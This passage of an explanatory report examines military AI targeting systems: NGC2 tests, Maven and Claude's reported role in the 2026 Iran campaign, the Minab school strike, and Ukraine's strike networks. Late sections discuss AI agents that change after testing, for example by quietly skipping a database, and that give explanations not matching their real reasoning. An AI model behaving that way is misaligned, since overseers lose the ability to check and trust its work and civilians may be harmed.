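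The speedup depends heavily on where the timing ends. If a shell averages 400 metres per second, it lands 100 seconds after firing. Adding those 100 seconds to both figures gives nearly 22 minutes for the old method and two minutes for the new one. The new method is then still about 11 times faster, compared with 60 times when the shell's flight is excluded.

The clock also started only when a sensor collected its data, so the timing excluded the search for the target and any wait for a satellite to pass overhead. Public accounts do not explain how the Army measured the original 20 minutes or give times for individual runs. Officials told C4ISRNET that the result depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2021) says only that the sequence was "supposedly" completed within 20 seconds. Roque, who watched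 the demonstration for Janes, wrote in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly" met its goal. The Army probably did pass some targets from satellite to gun in about 20 seconds, but there is no evidence that this was typical.

Conditions were also favourable. The Army planned the demonstrations around two sensors, two weapons and two targets at a time, and the targets were mock-ups. According to Breaking Defense's *Network, GPS Will Be Jammed In Project Convergence 2021* (2020), engineers needed six weeks to get the network working and were still correcting software during the exercise. No troops played the enemy, and the Army left jamming until the following year because it was joining many of the technologies for the first time.

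Even so, several shots failed. One drone passed a target to another, but the second lost its link and missed, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the trial, called the target-recognition software "brittle". *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020) reported that he also conceded the network was "not going to be sufficient to scale".

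### One request for fire, through four layers

The Army's current programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is supposed to work for a whole division and eventually the whole Army. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one set of shared data. The Army learned from the war in Ukraine that it needed command posts that were more mobile, so an interim project called C2 Fix gave some divisions lighter, mostly commercial equipment.

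GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications. Suppose a platoon leader sees an enemy mortar firing from a farm. Public accounts name the equipment but do not describe a complete mission, so some steps in this example are based on normal artillery practice.

The platoon leader opens an application on a handheld device, marks the farm on a map and asks for artillery fire. In the transport layer, the leader's radio sends the request to another soldier's radio, which relays it to a vehicle. The vehicle passes it by satellite or private 5G to a command post. If one route fails, the message may get through by another.

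The infrastructure layer consists of computers, storage and cloud services. A computer at the command post receives the request and keeps a local copy, because the Army wants units to be able to work without the cloud. The data layer then turns the request into a record that other applications can read. An airspace program can check whether a friendly drone is in the shell's path, and the map shows any patrols near the farm.

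The mission then returns to the application layer. Artillery software lists the howitzers within range, and an officer checks the target and the surrounding area before approving the mission. The software calculates where to point the gun and sends the settings to the crew, who aim, load and fire.

Each layer can fail in its own way, as these invented examples show.

| Layer | Fault | What the officer sees |
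|---|---|---|
| Transport | A hill blocks the radio signal | No request, or a late one |
| Infrastructure | A computer overheats and shuts down | A blank or frozen map |
| Data | Software reads a height in feet as metres | A normal-looking target, but the shell will miss |
| Applications | The map leaves out a friendly patrol | A farm that looks safe to fire at |

The faults in the data and application layers are more dangerous because the officer sees no warning on the screen. Adding radios or satellites would not help, since the network would still deliver the wrong information.

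### From howitzers in Colorado to a division in the Mojave

The defence company Anduril built one prototype of NGC2 with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The 4th Infantry Division tested it at Fort Carson, Colorado, in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. In the first exercise, in September 2025, soldiers fired 26 live missions with M777 howitzers, according to an Anduril article quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Crews using the new artillery software worked beside crews using the old system, and Anduril described "one team struggling with delays, the other firing digitally in seconds".

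A side-by-side trial is a good way to test such a claim, but neither Anduril nor the Army appears to have published the crews' times or how close their shells landed. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*, the company also said that the first round was fired 12 hours after the software was installed. That suggests the software was easy to set up, but it left little time to check for faults before live firing.

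Later results were mixed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives at Ivy Sting 3 and that some software was not ready, though it was not due until January. The Army Test and Evaluation Command assessed another Ivy Sting event in January and February 2026. GAO reports that the command found progress in all four layers and judged the communications resilient, but noted that the test had not stressed them to full capacity.

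The 25th Infantry Division tested a rival prototype from Lockheed Martin on its C2 Fix equipment in the Lightning Surge exercises. Lockheed said its software successfully supported live fire at the second exercise, in a release carried by ASDNews as *LM Team's NGC2 Prototype Enables Live Fires Execution for Mission Success* (2026). Measured times do not appear to be public for these exercises either. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's data layer as the common standard and assigned Lockheed to help introduce it, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

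The largest test came in July 2026, when about 10,000 people took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. For ten days the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 against the opposing force that trains American units there. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that live tracking of friendly positions was useful. They also said that equipment overheated, and some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. They reported fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data they needed.

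Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The same statement claims NGC2 has shortened the kill chain and lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gives no figures.

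Of the Army's two best-known tests, the one in 2020 used live ammunition but had no opponent. The 2026 test was a mock battle against an opponent, but the troops fired blanks, so it could not show whether the network's target positions were accurate enough to hit anything. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports simulated threats to the network. Public accounts do not give the strength of any jamming or the share of fire requests that got through.

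The claims have become bolder without better measurements to support them. Osborn (2026) wrote in November that going from identifying a target to attacking it now takes "milliseconds". An officer from the 4th Division, quoted in the same article, said only that fire requests were moving faster and more accurately. "Milliseconds" could at most describe how long software takes to process a message, because a radio signal needs about 240 milliseconds just to reach a geostationary satellite and return, and a howitzer crew needs far longer to aim and load.

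### The security memo of September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for deciding whether the prototype was safe enough to use, wrote an internal memo about its security on 5 September 2025, less than two weeks before soldiers fired its first howitzer missions. Reuters saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg carried its report. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw which information, could not "see what users are doing" and could not check that the software was secure.

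Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three more each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access, and recommended treating the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes another complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

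The published passages are about security. Chiulli did not say that the targeting software gave bad recommendations or that officers could not understand them. But the missing logs would have made a mistaken strike harder to investigate. Admiral Fogarty compared the *Vincennes* crew's memories with recorded data and showed that the airliner had been climbing. If someone had changed a target's position in the early NGC2 prototype, investigators might not have been able to tell who did it, or whether it was a careless soldier or an intruder.

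Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already resolved the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may be true but does not address the criticism of the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. The memo is also evidence that the Army's checks were working, since they caught the faults while the system was still a prototype. But soldiers were firing live shells with the prototype later that month, and it is unclear from the public replies which faults had been fixed by then.

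By August 2026 the Army had described several safeguards. According to Axios, every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams continue scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked for tampering.

These measures address the unchecked applications and give the Army a better view of what its software is doing. Public accounts do not confirm that the system now logs each user's actions or limits access by clearance, though GAO says the Army wants the data layer to manage security and access. If the system automatically isolates a suspect program that calculates artillery fire, gun crews need another way to calculate it until investigators clear the program.

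The checking will have to keep pace with a growing number of applications. NGC2 already had more than 40 in August. In October the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies to build more, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.

### Cost, schedule and broken links

The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with all four layers by the end of fiscal 2032. In its August 2026 report, GAO found that the Army had not specified which units would receive NGC2 in each year after 2027 or estimated the system's full lifetime cost.

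Once the 4th Division has the full system, 14 divisions and corps will remain. In February 2026 officials told GAO that their rough annual costs assumed equipping two units a year, which would cover only 12 between fiscal 2027 and 2032. This shortfall explains GAO's concern. Three months later an Army general gave a faster rate of two to three divisions a year, according to Smith (2026), in *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*. Three a year would be enough to meet the goal.

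The Army put the cost of the 4th Division's system at more than $1 billion. Equipping 11 divisions at that price would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the four corps or long-term support. Armoured divisions will probably cost more to equip than airborne ones.

Most of the money goes on hardware, the part of the system that overheated in the Mojave. Of the $3.3 billion that GAO identified in the fiscal 2026 request, 53 per cent was for transport and 37 per cent for infrastructure. The data and application layers, which include most of the AI, together accounted for about 10 per cent. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, told DefenseScoop that software for higher headquarters is easier to distribute than radios and computers for front-line units.

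The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a detailed schedule and estimate the total cost. It said that a schedule now listed units by year and that Army cost experts were checking an estimate (DefenseScoop, *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*). Both depend on full funding, and the Army requested nearly $4 billion for fiscal 2027. In October the commander of I Corps, the next formation to receive NGC2, said the timing would depend on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

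After the winter Ivy Sting event, the Army Test and Evaluation Command said that future tests would examine how NGC2's data layer and cloud work together when communications are blocked, weak or intermittent. It also planned to look at how the system translates data between formats, where it is vulnerable and how well it would survive new threats. The command's evaluation of Capstone 6 does not appear to be public.

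In the example of the request for fire on the farm, suppose two command posts lose contact for 20 minutes and each continues with its local copy of the data. A friendly patrol enters the farm and reports its position to the first post. The second post controls the howitzers, but its map doesn't show the patrol, so it could fire on friendly troops.

Restoring the link creates another problem if one post has marked the mortar as destroyed while the other has given it a new position. A rule that keeps the latest entry will keep the wrong one if a soldier typed in an old sighting after the mortar was hit. Officers could refuse to fire on old information, but their display would need to show when someone last saw the target and when the command post last heard from nearby patrols.

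## Maven Smart System and the 2026 air campaign against Iran

Admiral Aquilino wanted a network that could handle 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck more than that on 28 February 2026, when it began Operation Epic Fury, the American part of a joint air campaign with Israel against Iran. Central Command's staff prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers turn it into a list of targets. The first day's list included a primary school in the town of Minab, where two missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

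Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment in searching drone video for objects that might appear only briefly. Google, the first main contractor, did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the software. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* puts its price at $1.3 billion.

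### From an image to an approved strike

There appears to be no full public description of how Maven works. This table combines press accounts with normal US targeting practice.

| Step | What the software does | Machine learning or language model? | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks objects in images and video | Machine learning | Check what it marks |
| Fusion | Puts many kinds of data on one map | Partly machine learning | Resolve contradictions they notice |
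| Target nomination | Proposes and ranks targets | Reportedly both | Add, remove or reorder targets |
| Weapon suggestion | Compares available weapons and offers options | Reportedly a language model | Choose an option |
| Legal review | Displays the target's file | No confirmed role | Lawyers and other specialists assess the strike |
| Approval | Passes on the decision | No confirmed role | A commander approves or refuses |

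Detection models learn from images that people have labelled. Given a new image, a model draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a score between 0 and 1. If staff lower the cutoff for accepting detections from 0.9 to 0.5, they will find more missile launchers but also mistake more fuel lorries for launchers. It is harder to tell what a building is for from a satellite image of its roof than to tell what a vehicle is for from its shape, so for buildings planners rely heavily on a database in which intelligence analysts have recorded the purpose of each site.

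Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described it to Newsmax as "essentially an overlay". If the underlying database contains an old entry, Maven will show it on the same map as current drone video.

Accounts differ most on the role of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Newsmax reports that Claude lets people question Maven in ordinary language. An officer might ask which launchers have moved since midnight, then decide alone what to do about them. Verkkouutiset's *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*, a Finnish summary of a Washington Post report, describes a larger role, in which Maven and Claude together supplied the locations of targets and automatically ranked them. GZERO Media adds that Claude recommended which weapon to use. The Pentagon could have used Claude for all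 of this, but the press accounts rely on people familiar with the system, and no published record shows what Claude produced for any particular strike.

The accounts agree that a person made the final decision, so the senior review under Directive 3000.09 probably did not apply to Maven.

Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed over human approval. The company insisted that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products hours before the bombing began, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the campaign because it had no replacement ready. By officials' account, a commander approved each strike, so Anthropic's condition would not have prevented them. A ban on fully automated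 strikes does not specify how long a commander must spend reviewing a strike or what to check.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The Pentagon's main measure of the campaign was the number of targets hit. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reported about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets in six days. Money.bg, citing Central Command, put the total above 6,000 by the third week. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave a total of 13,000 after one month. On 10 November, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth still claimed "more than 13,000 targets struck" (Radar Online, *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'*, 2026).

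Thirteen thousand targets in 30 days is an average of 433 a day, which fits CSIS's estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The running totals fit less well. If the total passed 6,000 on day 15, American forces hit about 467 targets a day for the rest of the month, but if it passed 6,000 on day 21, they hit about 778 a day. Officials may have changed how they counted, since a "target" can be an entire base or one building on it. The figures don't show how many targets staff had identified correctly or how many the strikes destroyed.

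After an exceptional first day, the average fell to about 200 targets a day over the next five days, which suggests that staff had prepared much of the opening list before the war. The strike rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast people approved the targets.

Claims about Maven's speed refer to different tasks. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke of a system that shortens a kill chain from hours to seconds, while promoting his company's work. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sift through "vast amounts of data in seconds", which describes only data processing. NDTV reported that the kill chain had shrunk from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. The most specific account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in the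 Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They had no obvious reason to advertise the software, but they spoke anonymously and described only one part of the process. No one has published timings for the whole chain.

The staffing claims are even weaker. Money.bg reports that about 20 people did in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. The same two numbers appeared in a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco at Georgetown University. They came from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which compared its own targeting cell using Maven with the staff that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim about Iran may repeat that comparison, so it does not establish how many people reviewed targets in February 2026.

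It is also unclear how much the speed achieved. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". Former officials said that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Software can produce good targets quickly even in a war that is going badly, because people judge whether destroying those targets will end the war.

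### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, while classes were in session. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva soon said that 150 students had died, a figure Reuters could not confirm (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gave Iranian claims of 168 to 180 dead and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that only Iranian government sources had confirmed any number.

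In early April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Some reports from late 2026 still give more than 170. The prosecutor's total is probably the most reliable because it is itemised and lower than the government's earlier claims, although it comes from one side in the war. Early reports described a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 students on the prosecutor's list were boys.

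The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said on 14 July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. But there is strong evidence that the strike was American. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. American forces were attacking southern Iran, where Minab lies, while Israel concentrated on missile sites in the west. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had carried out the strike.

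### A target record nobody corrected

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. By 2017 it had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the rest of the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright murals, a football pitch and markings for children's games. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovene account of the case, notes that the school also had a website and a label on Google Maps. But the main US intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

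One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the main record. As on the *Vincennes*, correct information existed but did not reach the people deciding whether to fire.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and playground that commercial satellites had photographed by 2018. The military's images may have been older than the report suggests or not sharp enough, or staff may not have looked closely.

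In the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and planners had less time to finish their target list. The naval branch of the Revolutionary Guard was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have noticed the school. They map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, but Hegseth cut them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them in planning. Such reviews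 were routine but not compulsory. A review might not have saved the school, but looking for civilians near a target seems more likely to reveal a school than checking whether the target serves the campaign's objectives.

### The investigation in late 2026

In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. By July the Pentagon had delayed the final phase for months, according to a CNN report summarised in Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also carried CNN's account of a delay. In September Bloomberg's sources said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The CNN and Bloomberg reports may concern different parts of the investigation, since investigators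 had already interviewed service members involved in the strike, and CNN described a delay in the intelligence review.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike.

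Congress may not be able to force a quick release. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. The Senate's draft also seeks the report, and negotiators were still combining the two bills in October.

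UN investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. They said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### What AI contributed

The old database entry explains most of what happened. A planner working entirely on paper could have chosen the school from the same entry. Nobody corrected it before the launch because the analyst's note was not transferred, the planning was rushed and there was no civilian-harm review.

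There is no public evidence that an AI program independently selected the school, as some accounts suggest, or that Maven malfunctioned. GZERO Media warns that people now blame AI for mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it. In this case, however, officials say that the site's record passed through Maven.

According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Such reliance is a form of automation bias, and resembles the assumption on the *Gettysburg* that equipment was working because no fault had appeared. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. This may accurately describe its contract,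 but it leaves open whether Maven's display made clear how old the Minab record was.

Several facts that would settle AI's part are still missing from the public record:

- whether a person or a program first proposed the site for the 2026 list
- whether software raised its rank, and if so, whether Claude was involved
- what the reviewers saw about the site, and how long they spent on it
- whether staff working without Maven would have found the mistake

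The last of these questions may never have an answer. Slower work would have given people more chances to look at the site, but analysts had already left the record unchanged for years when they were in no hurry.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automatic check was technically possible, although it would find a note like the one from 2019 only if Maven could read the system that contained it. The function also gives staff more reason to expect a warning, which could make them less careful when none appears.

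### Fourteen minutes for each target

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the first day's targets, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the workload. Suppose 20 reviewers split 1,000 targets evenly and each works a 12-hour shift without a break. Each reviewer would have 50 targets and 14.4 minutes per target. If every target needed separate checks by a lawyer, an imagery specialist and a civilian-harm analyst, all drawn from the same 20 people, they would have an average of 4.8 minutes per check.

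If 1 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong, the day's list contains ten wrong targets. At the same rate, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include 130. The number that remains after review is

T × e × (1 − d)

where T is the number of targets, e the share that are wrong and d the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch half, five wrong targets a day still get through.

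More time increases d only when the reviewer can reach evidence of the mistake. Someone who spent a whole shift on the main database's entry for Minab would still have read that it was a military site, and a second reviewer with the same entry would probably have agreed. Checking the coordinates on a public map or a recent satellite image might have revealed the school in a few minutes.

This kind of check takes fairly little time for buildings, which do not move. At ten minutes each, one person can check 50 sites in 8 hours and 20 minutes, and 1,000 in 20 working days. The rush in late February can explain why staff missed the error at the end, but the military had about nine years to notice the new walls. For a mobile launcher, however, a check completed three weeks ago does not show what is parked beside it today.

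### Whether faster targeting reduces harm

Supporters of systems like Maven argue that better data protect civilians. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the military used to hold data it lacked the capacity to analyse. Software can search those data for reasons not to strike as well as for targets. It can also repeat the search every night for every site on a list, which no staff could do by hand. If people spend less time copying coordinates between screens, they can spend more on the doubtful cases. A Central Command spokesman said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

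The argument is sound if commanders use the saved time for checking. According to Bloomberg's sources, commanders had a shorter deadline and fewer people to look for civilians before the attack on Iran. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Whether Maven reduces harm depends at least as much on how militaries use it as on how well its software works.

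There is little public evidence that Maven reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the system's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This does not prove that Maven caused the rise, because the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began, and that alone could have increased the harm. But a claim that the software saves lives would need to be supported by a comparison showing less harm when it is used, and the Pentagon has not published one for Somalia or Iran.

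Critics expect approval to become a formality. Bade said Israeli personnel in Gaza had accepted a targeting system's recommendations "pretty uncritically". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI can speed up the kill chain but says analysts must know when to question a recommendation. The Minab case shows that this is hard to do.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks that better training would not be enough for the next generation of software. Her paper *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) is about AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a series of steps, carries them out with other software and remembers the results. In one of her examples, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent searches the available sensor data, finds that three cameras recorded a patch of blue like the hostage's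 clothing, and names a truck, with a probability that it is the right one.

An older program would have needed instructions for that search in advance, but the agent has to work out for itself what counts as evidence, which camera to trust, whether to task another sensor and when to stop looking. Davidovic argues that these are the judgments international proposals want people to make. A commander who approves the agent's answer has not made them, and usually cannot reconstruct them in the time available. She concludes that such agents are unsuitable for data fusion and battle management when lives depend on the result, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic.

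Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, but a general can ask an analyst what made a truck suspicious, and the analyst can refuse to sign an assessment or be punished for a careless one. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but it may not match the process that led to the agent's answer. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where the agent leaves no record that an officer can check against the original images. It applies less to a program that only sorts reports by date. It is unknown how much of Maven was in either category in February, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have got with agents for data fusion.

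### Agent Network and the difficulty of testing agents

The Pentagon is moving towards the systems that worry her. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for work on agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing methods could fulfil such a promise. It reviewed 240 testing practices and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind them.

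A conventional test relies on a representative sample. An image detector's error rate on 10,000 pictures like those it will process in service is a reasonable forecast of its error rate there. An agent chooses its own sources and tools as it works, so testers cannot easily define a representative sample of its behaviour. Scoring only the final answer is also inadequate, because an agent might name the correct building after reading the wrong file.

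Errors can accumulate too. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, it falls to 36 per cent. The chance may be higher if the agent checks its own work, or lower if it treats an early mistake as fact.

Memory creates a less familiar problem, because an agent that learns from experience can change after it is tested. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. This calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Suppose an agent finds on Monday that one database is slow and usually agrees with another, and stops consulting it on Tuesday. Monday's test results no longer describe the agent, even though its makers have issued no update.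 If the neglected database holds the only note about a new school, skipping it makes the agent faster but more dangerous, because it would miss the school.

Richard and colleagues also warn that agents that pass their tests individually can still fail when they work together. One agent might correctly report that a site is "probably" military, and another might correctly rank military sites by importance. If the word "probably" is dropped when the first agent's report passes to the second, the commander sees a firm recommendation, and investigators may struggle to say which agent was at fault.

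The remaining difficulty is human supervision, which agents make harder because they work quickly, change over time and pass tasks to one another. The researchers identify this problem but do not assess solutions, which would require experiments with human operators. Those experiments are the most important ones for finding out whether human approval is meaningful, and testing the software alone cannot replace them.

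The researchers think developers could make narrower promises than a general claim that an agent is safe for targeting. A developer could define the missions the agent may perform, measure how much its answers vary between runs, and set fixed limits on it in ordinary code. For example, the code could keep any building off a target list until a named person had compared it with an image from the past 30 days. Engineers can test such a limit thoroughly because it does not depend on what the agent concludes. Test results would also have an expiry date, and a named official would have to decide whether the agent could stay in use beyond that date. There appears to be no public account of which limits Agent Network has, or of who would have the authority to switch it off during a war.

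## Ukraine's strike networks and their dependence on commercial links

Ukrainian volunteers began working on faster targeting in 2014, during the war with Russian-backed separatists in the east. Drones were already finding targets, but reports reached artillery crews through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time a gun fired. Three programs grew out of this problem. Delta is a shared map of friendly and enemy forces. Kropyva runs on gunners' tablets and calculates where to point a gun. GIS Arta works out which gun should fire at which target.

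All three run on ordinary computers, phones or tablets. Much of their data travels over Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX and outside Ukraine's control.

### One target, several units

In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes how sightings are usually reported. An operator watches about 30 live drone feeds in Vezha, Delta's video application, while a second program, Avengers, scans a larger pool of feeds and flags probable vehicles. A person checks the picture, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows (sometimes just "car" or "unknown") and publishes it to Delta. Nearby users with permission then see a marker on their maps, with an image, the time, the position and the name or handle of whoever made the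 report attached.

When a gun is chosen to strike a target, Kropyva uses the positions of the gun and the target, the type of shell and the weather to calculate the direction and elevation. Kropyva and Delta share data but are not fully integrated, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, so soldiers may still have to copy some details from one to the other. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta for all data exchange, but Janes noted that it was unclear when this would happen. Replacing Kropyva would be hard because 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units adopted it, according to a figure that Sacra's *KrattWorks Integrates with Kropyva* attributes to CSIS.

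In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) describe an attack they watched from an underground command post. On a video screen, the frame around a Russian soldier sprinting along a line of trees turned red. A duty officer typed in his coordinates, which marked his position with a diamond on the map of every unit in the area, and within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first missed. The officer sent the position and a video of the failed attack to drone teams from two other units so that they could try. When units relied on radio, the officer would have had to call each team separately.

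A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told the same reporters that artillery once took at least 20 minutes to fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied the figure to drones, but the officer was describing artillery. Like the US Army's 20-second claim, his figure excludes the search for the target and the shell's flight. It is also one officer's recollection, not a measured average, though it is believable because he does this work. A cut from 20 minutes to four would make the area where a moving vehicle could be 25 times smaller.

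The claims for GIS Arta are bolder and less well supported. Artificial Weapons' *GrAI-assisted Artillery (GIS Arta)*, a page on an anonymous website, says that the program cut the time for a fire mission from 20 minutes to under one. Software can choose a gun in seconds, but a crew that has to load and aim would struggle to fire within the same minute unless it was already waiting for the order.

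### Why phones and tablets were enough

Phones come with a touchscreen, a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver and encryption, and soldiers already know how to use them, so the volunteers had to write only the software. They began with a map and added functions as soldiers asked for them, such as a timetable that keeps drone crews from jamming one another. Delta's lead developer counted more than 30 software releases in 2022. CSIS contrasts this with CJADC2, which the Pentagon planned from the top down before units had a product they used every day.

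Starlink solved the problem of getting data to the front. Russia opened its 2022 invasion with a cyberattack that disabled tens of thousands of satellite terminals, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and Starlink replaced them. Because SpaceX had already paid for the satellites, Ukraine needed only dishes, and it had received more than 50,000 by April 2025.

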